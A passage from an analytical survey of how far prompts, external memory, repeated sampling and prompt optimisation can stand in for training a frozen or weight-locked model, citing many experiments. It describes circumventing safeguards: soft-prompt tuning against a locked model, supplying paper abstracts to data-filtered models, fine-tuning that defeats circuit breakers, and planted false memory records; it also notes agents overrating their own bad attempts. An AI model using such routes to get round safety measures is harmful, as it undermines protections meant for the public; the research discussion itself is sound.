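A more general account arrived in 2025. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that each attention layer feeds into an ordinary neural network with a first weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be what attention passes on without the examples and $a'$ what it passes on with them. Then

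$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

so adding the examples has exactly the same effect as leaving them out and changing $W$ by $\Delta W$. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose $W = 4$ and the examples move $a$ from 2 to 3. The output is 12, and a weight of 6 would have given 12 without the examples.

Prompting is equivalent to training only in a weak sense. The matching weight change differs from token to token, while fine-tuning makes one change for all of them. If the examples move $a$ from 1 to 3 at another position, for instance, the matching weight there is 12, not 6. The identity also holds for a model with random weights, so it can't explain why examples improve a trained model's answers. Dherin and colleagues found that, in transformers trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the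 same direction as those from real fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way, but this isn't a result about large language models.

There is a quite different explanation, on which the examples help the model recognise a task it already knows. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, whose prior beliefs about tasks come from its training data:

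$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{task})\,P(\text{task})$$

Suppose training included two tasks, "add one" and "double". The pair 1 → 2 fits both, but 2 → 4 rules out "add one", so the model answers 6. The gradient step gave the same answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which process produced it. The two accounts predict different results when the right task was missing from training. If $P(\text{task})$ is zero, no number of examples will raise it. Genewein and colleagues argue that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

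Large models probably do some of both. They were trained on so many tasks that it is hard to show that any particular one was missing, and a new task may be a combination of old ones.

### Proofs that prompts are universal

Several theoretical papers seem to imply that prompting can do much more. According to *Ask, and it shall be given*, there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has a related result for approximating continuous functions. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove that even one attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given a suitable prefix before the input. The prefix is a series of vectors that need not correspond to any words.

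These results don't apply to a released model. If they did, a training lock would be pointless. The theorems state that *some* transformer exists for which every function has a prompt, but a person with a downloaded model needs to know whether *that* transformer has a prompt for the function they want. In the proof by Petrov and colleagues, the weights are "constructed rather than trained", and the other results depend on a similar choice, though less visibly. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* shortens the prompts by replacing a standard component in the transformer's first layer with a specially designed one, which a user can't do through the prompt.

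Prefix length is also a problem. The 2024 proof gives a sufficient prefix length for an error of $\epsilon$, and this length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the sphere. At $m = 8$, the smallest case the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the permitted error multiplies that length by about $10^{114}$. Much shorter prefixes may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prefix short enough to use will work.

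The objection about special weights is somewhat weaker now that Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, have proved that almost any random choice of weights works for a one-layer network. Their method uses a soft prompt, a series of vectors inserted at the start of the input in place of words. Given a set of sample inputs and answers, they solve a system of equations to find one vector per sample. The layer then returns a weighted average of the sample answers, where samples closer to the query count more.

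An untrained network can be made to approximate a function, but the information comes from sample answers in the prompt, which the network interpolates between. The number of samples needed grows quickly. With noisy samples of a reasonably smooth function of ten variables, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many samples. An agent's next action depends on a record that may run to many thousands of tokens, and no one can write a table that covers the possibilities.

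### What a prefix cannot do to a given model

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, examines what a prefix can do when a model's weights are fixed.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in the user's input. Put a prefix of one vector in front, and suppose it attracts a share $p_i$ of the attention. The shares for the rest of the input become

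$$A'_{ij} = (1 - p_i)\,A_{ij}$$

If a position used to divide its attention 60%, 30% and 10% between three words, and the prefix takes half, the new shares are 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The layer's output at that position changes from $t_i$ to $p_i v + (1 - p_i)\,t_i$, where $p_i$ is the prefix's share of the attention and $v$ depends only on the prefix. A prefix can therefore push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't change the relative attention among the words. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

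Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

They trained another model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. With no indication of which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix could also produce a task it hadn't been trained on, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But when the new task was to replace each digit with the number of times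 it appeared, accuracy was 1%. A small weight update with exactly as many adjustable numbers reached 92% on this counting task in a model with fewer layers, so the prefix didn't fail because it had too few of them.

A prefix could thus select and combine skills the model already had, but could not add a missing one. I would not draw strong conclusions from models this small, and the paper also leaves open how far these limits apply to large ones.

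The strict result also applies only to the layer where the prefix enters. By changing that layer's output, a prefix can change which positions the next layer attends to, though less freely than fine-tuning can.

Soft prompts also matter for locked models because anyone who holds the weights can tune a soft prompt by gradient descent without changing the weights. A lock like Spectral Deformation preserves the function from input vectors to outputs, so it must also preserve the gradient of the outputs with respect to those vectors. Tuning a soft prompt should therefore be as easy as it was before the lock was applied, apart from rounding errors.

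### Hundreds of examples, three examples, and rewards

Petrov and colleagues predicted in 2023 that in-context learning would probably fail at translation into a language the model had never seen, no matter how many translated sentences the prompt contained. Longer context windows soon made it possible to test this. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes giving the model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock and colleagues, 2024) later found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and little from the grammatical explanations.

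Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the approach more broadly in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, putting hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. On many tasks, accuracy kept rising well past the handful of examples that earlier prompts could hold. In one test, they swapped the labels on statements about finance so that the correct answers contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. The model needed a large number of examples to overcome its habits. They also replaced human-written solutions with the model's own, keeping those that reached the right final answer, and this often worked as well or better. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 on linear and non-linear functions of numbers and reports that they were competitive with standard statistical methods such as random forests.

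These results weaken the simple claim that prompts can only select among abilities the model already has. They are less encouraging for agents than they look, because the examples were short. A labelled sentence takes a few dozen tokens, but the record of one agent's attempt can fill much of a context window, so a builder can't fit a thousand such records in a prompt.

A few examples in the prompt are enough to make a base model behave like an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the two preferred the same next token at most positions. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and warnings. The paper's method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples of good answers before every question. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B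 matched or beat the post-trained versions on a test of about a thousand requests, judged mainly by GPT-4.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao et al., 2024) then tested URIAL on an established conversation benchmark. URIAL fell short of instruction fine-tuning, especially with more capable base models, and extra examples didn't close the gap. Both papers concern answers to questions. A model can copy a good tone from three examples, but that doesn't help much when a command fails 40 steps into a task.

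Learning from rewards is closer to what an agent needs. Here the prompt contains the model's earlier answers with a score for each, and nobody supplies the correct answer. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea et al., 2024) tested this on classification tasks with models of 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The models improved as the record grew, but they learned mainly from rewarded answers and made poor use of their mistakes.

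Song and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer tasks in *Reward Is Enough*. The program adds each attempt and its score to the prompt, then has the model try again. This beat older methods in which the model writes criticism of its own work. The tests covered arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. The method still helped when the model scored its own attempts.

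Theory now partly supports these experimental results. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, for each procedure in a broad class that learns from feedback, there is a frozen transformer that can carry it out over a fixed number of turns to any desired accuracy. The proof again constructs the weights rather than showing that training produces them. It also lets the number of layers grow in proportion to the number of turns, whereas a released model has a fixed number of layers.

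### Supplying what training left out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a prompt can replace missing training. It trained language models from scratch on data without the documents about dangerous biology that its filters had removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

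The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still resisted the attack. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so computing power is a modest obstacle. The researchers expect good data to be a bigger one, since the collection they trained on, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

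Prompting with 16 questions and their answers did not restore the knowledge either. The examples showed the model what kind of answer to give, but they didn't contain the facts needed for the next question.

Filtering had held up against 300 million tokens of training, but it did not stop models from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. A second defence, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the forbidden subject. Models with both defences often failed even when given the abstract, but fine-tuning them before supplying it defeated every combination of defences.

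The conclusions from this test are limited because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so it measured reading rather than the ability to plan an experiment. They also point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model.

The filtered models could use the abstracts because filtering had left their ability to read intact. Without that ability, the abstracts would have been useless. The same distinction between facts and skills applies to agents. For example, an agent that handles refunds might search for a customer by name and find nothing. Adding the customer's account number, which is a fact, to the prompt solves the problem. It takes skill to realise that the name may be misspelled, try the email address instead, and check that the account found belongs to the right person.

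Instructions can replace part of that skill with written rules. A builder who has seen a search by name find nothing can add a rule to search by email when that happens. The model then only needs to recognise the situation and follow the rule. A program can also collect such rules from one task to the next. Rules work for mistakes that somebody has foreseen, but they help less when a search returns two customers with the same name, or when a refund goes through although the tool reported an error, unless the model can already work out what an unexpected result means.

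How much a prompt can teach an agent depends a good deal on the job. An agent that handles refunds sees the same few dozen problems every week, and a patient builder could write rules for most of them. When an agent repairs unfamiliar software, new problems come up all the time. Rules written in advance cover few of these, so the model has to rely on its training, perhaps with some help from example trajectories in the prompt.

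## Memory kept outside the model

The model can write an agent's rules instead of a builder writing them by hand. After each task, the scaffold can prompt the model to write rules and then store them in a database. When a similar task comes up, the scaffold adds the relevant rules to the model's input. The agent may then do better on its hundredth task than on its first, even though the model stays frozen.

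Most of these systems run the same cycle:

1. Read: the scaffold searches the memory for entries that resemble the new task and adds them to the input.
2. Act: the model works through the task in the usual loop.
3. Judge: a test, a person or another call to a model decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. Write: the scaffold stores a record of the attempt, or has the model write a lesson and stores that.

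Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, put the cycle into symbols. Let $s$ be the current situation and $M$ the memory. The retriever picks an entry $c$ with probability $\mu(c \mid s, M)$, and the frozen model then takes action $a$ with probability $p(a \mid s, c)$. The agent as a whole takes that action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

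Suppose a refund agent can't find a customer by name, and its memory holds two cases, one about a misspelled name and one about an expired coupon. The model searches by email address 90% of the time after reading the first case and 20% of the time after reading the second. If the retriever picks each case half the time, the agent searches by email 55% of the time. If the retriever picks the misspelled-name case 90% of the time, the agent searches by email 83% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

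### Reflections and reusable code

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one of the early systems, stored a few sentences of self-criticism after each failure. In one ALFWorld game, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1, but it picked up the mug and left to look for a lamp. It tried twice to switch one on at desk 2, which had no lamp. After failing, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. With this text in its input, the agent went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

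The model's diagnosis was wrong. The order didn't matter, and the model took the mug first anyway on its second attempt. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which is specific to that room.

The agent used a GPT-3 model and kept only its last three reflections, to avoid overfilling the context window. Over 12 rounds of attempts at the same 134 games, it completed 130. Without reflections, the same agent could also retry after failures, but it stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

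Reflexion worked less well elsewhere. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving. A weak open model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of a set of programming problems with or without reflections. On 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with reflections and tests it wrote itself. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept changing programs that were already correct.

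*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored working programs instead. Its agent played Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to achieve it, and revised the program in response to errors and messages from the game. Once a separate GPT-4 call judged that the program had achieved the goal, the scaffold added the program to a library, where later programs could build on it.

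Voyager finds old programs by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold computes an embedding for each program's description and for the new situation, then puts the five closest programs into the language model's input.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's library in a fresh world with four new goals and three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded all 12 times with the library and 11 times without it, but without it needed more rounds of prompting, such as 26 instead of 18 to make a compass. AutoGPT failed all 12 times on its own and succeeded 4 times with the library. The library therefore helped both agents, but most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT came from the rest of Voyager's scaffold.

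### Past cases and written procedures

Memento, from 2025, stores cases that each hold a task, the plan the model made for it, and a label for success or failure. For a new task, one model reads the most similar cases and writes a plan, and a second model carries out each step with tools. Zhou and colleagues tested it mainly on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and using other tools, with up to 50 steps for the hardest. GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and OpenAI's o3 carried out the steps.

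The agent went through GAIA's 165 validation questions three times while its memory filled up, and answered 87.88% of them correctly at least once (pass@3). The paper also gives a pass@1 of 70.91% for the same pair of models. Three tries would help an agent with no memory too, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure what the memory added. On GAIA's separate test set of about 300 questions, the agent scored 79.40% using the cases from validation as its memory.

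The tests with memory switched off used other benchmarks and the smaller o4-mini instead of o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini alone got 21.5% right. Adding tools raised this to 84.8%, adding a planner to 89.7%, and adding the case memory to 95.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the same steps gave 8.7%, 15.8%, 17.4% and 24.4%. Cases collected from four question-answering datasets also improved the agent's results on three others by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

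Most of the agent's improvement across repeated passes didn't come from its stored cases. Over five passes through a collection of question-answering tasks, the agent improved from 80.46% to 85.44% with its best form of memory, and from 78.65% to 84.47% without case memory.

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the cases with skills, which are folders containing a written procedure, prompts and helper scripts. After a wrong answer, a model reads the trajectory, picks the skill most responsible for the failure and rewrites its files. The scaffold tries the new version on a made-up test and restores the old version if the new one fails. If a skill keeps failing, the model writes a new one.

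The experiments used Gemini-3.1-Flash, and the judge could see the correct answers during learning. The baseline retrieved skills the same way but never rewrote them. After learning from 100 GAIA questions, the agent scored 66.0% on 65 new ones, compared with 52.3% for the baseline. The difference is about nine questions, so chance could explain a good part of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent learned from 788 questions and scored 38.7% on the 342 test questions, compared with 17.9% for the baseline. This gap is much too large to be chance.

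*NLPG* (natural-language policy gradients; Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stores shorter instructions and attaches each one to a single part of the scaffold, such as the part that writes search queries. A model works backwards from a wrong answer through the recorded steps, finds where the mistake began and writes a correction for that step. The scaffold ranks corrections by how many failures support them and how confident the model is in them, and adopts a new set only if it improves results on held-out examples. In one case, the agent answered "musician" where the question called for "guitarist". An instruction to be specific changed its second search query and fixed the answer.

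NLPG raised Qwen3-8B's average score over three benchmarks from 38.19% to 59.00%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 44.04% to 63.33%. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B's weights reached only 39.29%. The benchmarks test question answering, fact checking and following instructions rather than long tasks, so these results don't establish that written memory beats agentic training. NLPG also diagnoses failures using the correct answers, which contain more information than the scores used in reinforcement learning.

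### Learning from feedback at a bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested memory on work closer to a real job. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agent attempted 97 customer service tasks for a simulated bank four times each, with another model playing the customer. The tasks come from a newer part of τ-bench.

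The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between conversations. A second version was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In both learning versions, the model then wrote a rule for what to do or avoid in a particular situation. The memory started empty, and the agent had to choose to search it.

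| Model | Memory | One attempt | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large | From success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large | From corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude | 28.9% | 51 of 97 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 11.5% |
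| Claude Sonnet 5 | From corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral | 31.4% | 46 of 97 | 16.5% |

With corrections, Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 2.6 times as often as the baseline. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with five when it had only success or failure to learn from.

The share of tasks that Mistral solved all four times didn't change, but this measure misses learning, because an agent that fails once, stores the right rule and then succeeds three times still counts as having failed the task. A better measure is how often a success is followed by another success on the same task. With corrections, this was 65% for Mistral, hardly better than the 61% without memory, and 83% for Claude, compared with 70% without memory. Both models could solve more tasks with corrections, but only Claude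 became clearly more consistent.

Mistral did better with the rules from Claude's memory than with its own, and better than Claude did with no memory. It also solved three times as many tasks on all four attempts as it had without memory. Because a memory is text, anybody can copy it from a strong model's agent to a weaker one, even if the weaker model's weights are locked.

However, the agents were repeating tasks whose solutions they had already received, and the rules had to quote the correct actions word for word. One could therefore object that the agents were just copying answers from memory. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent still had to recognise which rule applied. Doing so takes real skill, but a narrower one than handling a new kind of request.

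### What "no training" leaves out

The models in the recent experiments had already been trained to use tools. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to do this with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.1, Gemini-3.1-Flash, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 also had post-training for tool use. These experiments therefore measure what memory adds to a model that can already act, not whether memory could replace agentic training. Reflexion and Voyager come closer to testing that, because they used models from before developers routinely trained models on long tasks with tools, though those models had already had post-training to follow instructions.

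Some systems also train a small network beside the frozen model. Memento can retrieve cases by similarity alone, but its better version trains a two-layer network to predict whether a case will help. If $Q$ is the predicted chance of success and $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the loss is

$$-r \log Q - (1 - r)\log(1 - Q)$$

If the retriever gives a case an 80% chance of helping, the loss is 0.22 when the attempt succeeds and 1.61 when it fails, and a failure changes the retriever's weights more. Because the retriever is a separate network, it can be trained while the large model stays frozen.

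This extra training seems to matter little so far. In the five-pass test, Memento's trained retriever scored 0.6 points higher than plain similarity search. Memento-Skills fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter embedding model to choose skills, which raised the agent's success rate from 79% to 80% of tasks. With keyword search, the agent succeeded on only 50%, so good retrieval matters, but an ordinary embedding model provides most of the benefit without fine-tuning.

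Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, do something close to reinforcement learning without training any network. Their method, EARN, has an agent play the same game many times and stores a numerical credit for each action that led to a higher score. The model proposes actions with probabilities $p_0(a)$, and the scaffold adjusts them:

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{\beta A(a)}$$

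Here $A(a)$ is the action's stored credit relative to the alternatives, and $\beta$ sets how strongly credits shift the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "go north" 80% and "take key" 20%, their credits are −1 and +1, and $\beta = 1$. The adjusted probabilities are about 35% and 65%, so the agent will probably take the key.

In the last few games, the scaffold replays a stored sequence of actions for as long as the situation matches the record. For text adventures, replay avoided around 80% of the usual calls to the model in the last four games. This works because the game hardly changes. EARN had the best or joint best score in 31 of 33 settings.

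Other systems freeze only the original weights. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) attached 11 small trained networks to a frozen Qwen3-4B to insert remembered facts into its attention calculations. The system retrieved the right fact for 94.4% of 54 simple inputs but only 57.6% of all 132 inputs. The proof that a locked model behaves identically in a scaffold doesn't cover this system, because it works on the model's internal activity.

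### Where memory breaks

Wrong diagnoses like the one in the mug example are common. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a manual check of lessons that agents had drawn from their failures. For Qwen3.5-27B, each of four kinds of error appeared in 33% to 47% of the memory updates. One kind was blaming the wrong cause, as when an agent on the wrong page of a website took the filters there as proof that it had reached the right category. Stronger models generally made fewer of these errors, so weaker models, which most need the lessons, are also likely to write worse ones.

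Errors can also build up as a model revises its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of storing memory. Rewriting the notes in place gave 43.2% accuracy, adding new notes without changing old ones gave 50.0%, and keeping the raw trajectories gave 76.6%. The models grouped unrelated cases together and drew overly general rules, and each rewrite carried over mistakes from the last.

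Deleting a wrong rule may not get rid of it, because the model may derive it again from the record of an attempt that the rule shaped. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this problem in *More Memory, Worse Agents* and suggest storing only trajectories and outcomes, and writing fresh guidance for each new task. Of the memory designs they tested, this one had the highest success rate on held-out tasks and used the fewest model calls.

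Raw trajectories quickly fill the context window. Memento avoids this by storing only the final step of each trajectory. Its accuracy rose from 72.2% with no retrieved cases to 78.5% with four, its best result, and was 78.1% with 32. Retrieval is also unreliable. Even the fine-tuned retriever in Memento-Skills ranked a suitable skill first only 58% of the time. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that missing or poorly matched trajectories could make an agent worse at new tasks.

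A lesson that is correct for one task can mislead an agent on another. In *When Should Agents Remember* (2026), stored lessons often helped with similar tasks but hurt performance on tasks that only looked similar, and broad lessons did the most harm. For example, a rule to send a new card whenever a customer can't find theirs works for lost cards, but a stolen card may first require a fraud check. The paper proposes testing each lesson on such lookalike tasks before storing it permanently.

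Lessons can also go out of date. In the bank experiment, the instructions forbade the model to contradict a rule that came from a correct solution. This makes sense in a test whose answers never change. At a real bank, such a rule could stay in memory after the policy behind it had changed, although the agent also had instructions to trust the policy documents over its memory.

All of this gets worse when the judge is unreliable. Memento-Skills and NLPG learned with the help of correct answers, and Tablan and colleagues' agent received perfect verdicts, but few real jobs provide either. When Reflexion relied on tests the model had written, its score on one set of Python problems fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, because about 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which agents overrated some of their own bad attempts and then reused them.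 It also cites attacks in which someone plants false records in an agent's memory.

Even good lessons often fail to carry over to new tasks. In the first round of the bank experiment, the agents attempted each of the 97 tasks once. By the later tasks, the memory held lessons from most of the others, yet the agents with corrections solved about as many tasks as the agents without memory (9 compared with 6 for Mistral, and 26 compared with 22 for Claude). In Memento-Skills, the agent never used most of its GAIA skills on the test questions, because no test question was similar enough. Skills carried over better on Humanity's Last Exam, where a procedure refined on one biology question often applied to another.

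Memory, like rules written in advance, therefore helps most with repetitive work, and only if somebody can check the results. A criminal who runs the same fraud on thousands of people and can see which attempts bring in money meets both conditions. An agent may find nothing useful to retrieve for a long task unlike any it has done before.

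## Automatic search over attempts, prompts and scaffold code

When an agent's memory holds nothing useful for a task, a builder can still use more computation on the task. The scaffold can run the task several times and keep one result. A program can also try many versions of the prompt or the scaffold's code and keep whichever scores best. None of these methods changes the model's weights, but nearly all of them need a way to tell good results from bad ones.

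### Several attempts and a check

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time and the scaffold runs eight independent attempts. All eight fail with probability $0.7^8$, about 6%, so at least one succeeds 94% of the time. But the scaffold has to return a single result, and if it picks one at random, the success rate is still 30%.

A test that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones can filter the eight attempts. Each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and a 7% chance ($0.7 \times 0.1$) of being wrong but accepted, so about 81% of accepted answers are correct. The test rejects all eight attempts about 2% of the time, so choosing at random among the accepted answers succeeds about 79% of the time.

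Running more than eight attempts adds very little. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, and the test accepts a share $T$ of correct answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the limit on the success rate as

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

which is 81% in this example, however many attempts the scaffold makes. The limit is much lower on harder tasks. If the model solves a task only 5% of the time, the same test gives a limit of about 34%, because most of the accepted answers are now wrong. Getting back to 81% would take a test that accepts only about 1.2% of wrong answers.

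Running an unreliable check several times and taking the majority verdict can make results worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which this lowers the limit from 56% to 50%, because most of the wrong answers pass the check more than half the time. This is a risk when the check is another language model.

If the answers are short enough to compare, the scaffold can choose the most common one instead of testing them. This voting works when the correct answer turns up more often than any particular wrong answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per maths problem and found many problems that the model solved only rarely. Voting tends to miss those rare correct answers.

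Selection therefore works best on tasks with a good check. Proof checkers are close to ideal, and so is a private test machine for someone looking for a software flaw. Software tests, however, often miss errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) selected programs with standard tests and graded them with stricter ones, which exposed failures that the standard tests missed. Market reports and legal advice have no easy check, so a person has to read every draft to choose one.

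### Better samples from a base model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found a way to use extra computation without needing a check. According to one theory, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce more of the reasoning that the base model already considered highly probable. Whether it also adds new abilities is a separate dispute. Karan and Du tried to get the same effect from a base model by changing only how a program samples text from it.

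If $p(x)$ is the probability of a whole reply $x$, the method aims to draw replies with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$ for reasoning tasks. This makes likely replies much more likely. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, instead sharpens the choice of each token separately.

Suppose a reply can begin with A or B. A leads to one possible reply, with probability 0.4, and B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature raises the probability of each opening to a power, here 4, which gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.6^4$, so it starts with A only 16% of the time. The new method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete reply to that power before adding them up. B's weight is then $3 \times 0.2^4$, and the method starts with A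 84% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one likely reply over one that leads to several less likely replies.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so the program approximates. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the more probable text. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block, and later rewrites can also change earlier blocks. With this method, the model generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual for a typical maths answer.

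On a set of 500 maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with power sampling, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On short programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%, though the training had covered only maths. Lowering the temperature alone raised the maths score to 69.0%, so most of the gain on those problems didn't require power sampling.

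These tests involved single replies, so they don't show that power sampling would make a base model a good agent. If the model gives its highest probability to the wrong action, sharpening will make that action more common. The method needs only the model's token probabilities, so anyone with locked weights can use it, but it is slow. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to speed it up in *Sample Where You Struggle* by rewriting mainly from points where the next token is most uncertain.

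### Rewriting the prompt

A scaffold that makes eight attempts at every task pays for all eight every time. A better prompt costs something to find but can then serve for thousands of tasks. The best-known method for finding one automatically is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe as a mixture of written reflection and evolution. The scaffold may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for writing answers. GEPA works as follows:

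1. Start a pool containing the original set of prompts, and score it on a set of validation tasks.
2. Choose a set of prompts from the pool to revise.
3. Run it on three training tasks, and record the model's text, the tool results, the scores and any written feedback.
4. Give this record to a language model, which rewrites one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on all the validation tasks.
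6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the version with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 2 matters. GEPA keeps any version that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another version is at least as good on every task. Suppose version A solves only the first of three tasks and version B solves the other two. B has the better average, but GEPA still revises A a third of the time, in case A contains a useful idea that B lacks. On four benchmarks, this rule averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the best version.

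In one run, the prompt for a second Wikipedia search began as a one-line instruction to produce a query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, including a warning not to paraphrase the original question. Under the new prompt, if the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the model was supposed to search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3-8B. The six benchmarks tested answering questions that need several Wikipedia pages, checking facts, following precise instructions, protecting private information, and solving two sets of maths problems. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per benchmark, and GRPO used 24,000. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA scored higher on every benchmark except AIME-2025,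 a set of 30 competition maths problems, where it scored 32% and GRPO scored 38%.

The result is impressive, but it has the same weaknesses as NLPG's. None of the six benchmarks is a long agent task, and GEPA learned from more than scores. On the Wikipedia questions, for instance, its feedback listed the relevant documents the system had failed to find. The published tables also give only one score per method and benchmark, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the search were repeated.

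Later tests have been less favourable. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tried GEPA on five models and seven benchmarks, and the average score rose only from 59.0 to 59.9. That paper proposes a rival method and allowed little computation, so it probably understates what GEPA can do. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at tic-tac-toe. The model played better, but the number of different move sequences in 200 games against one opponent fell from 96 to six, and this repetition makes repeated attempts less useful.

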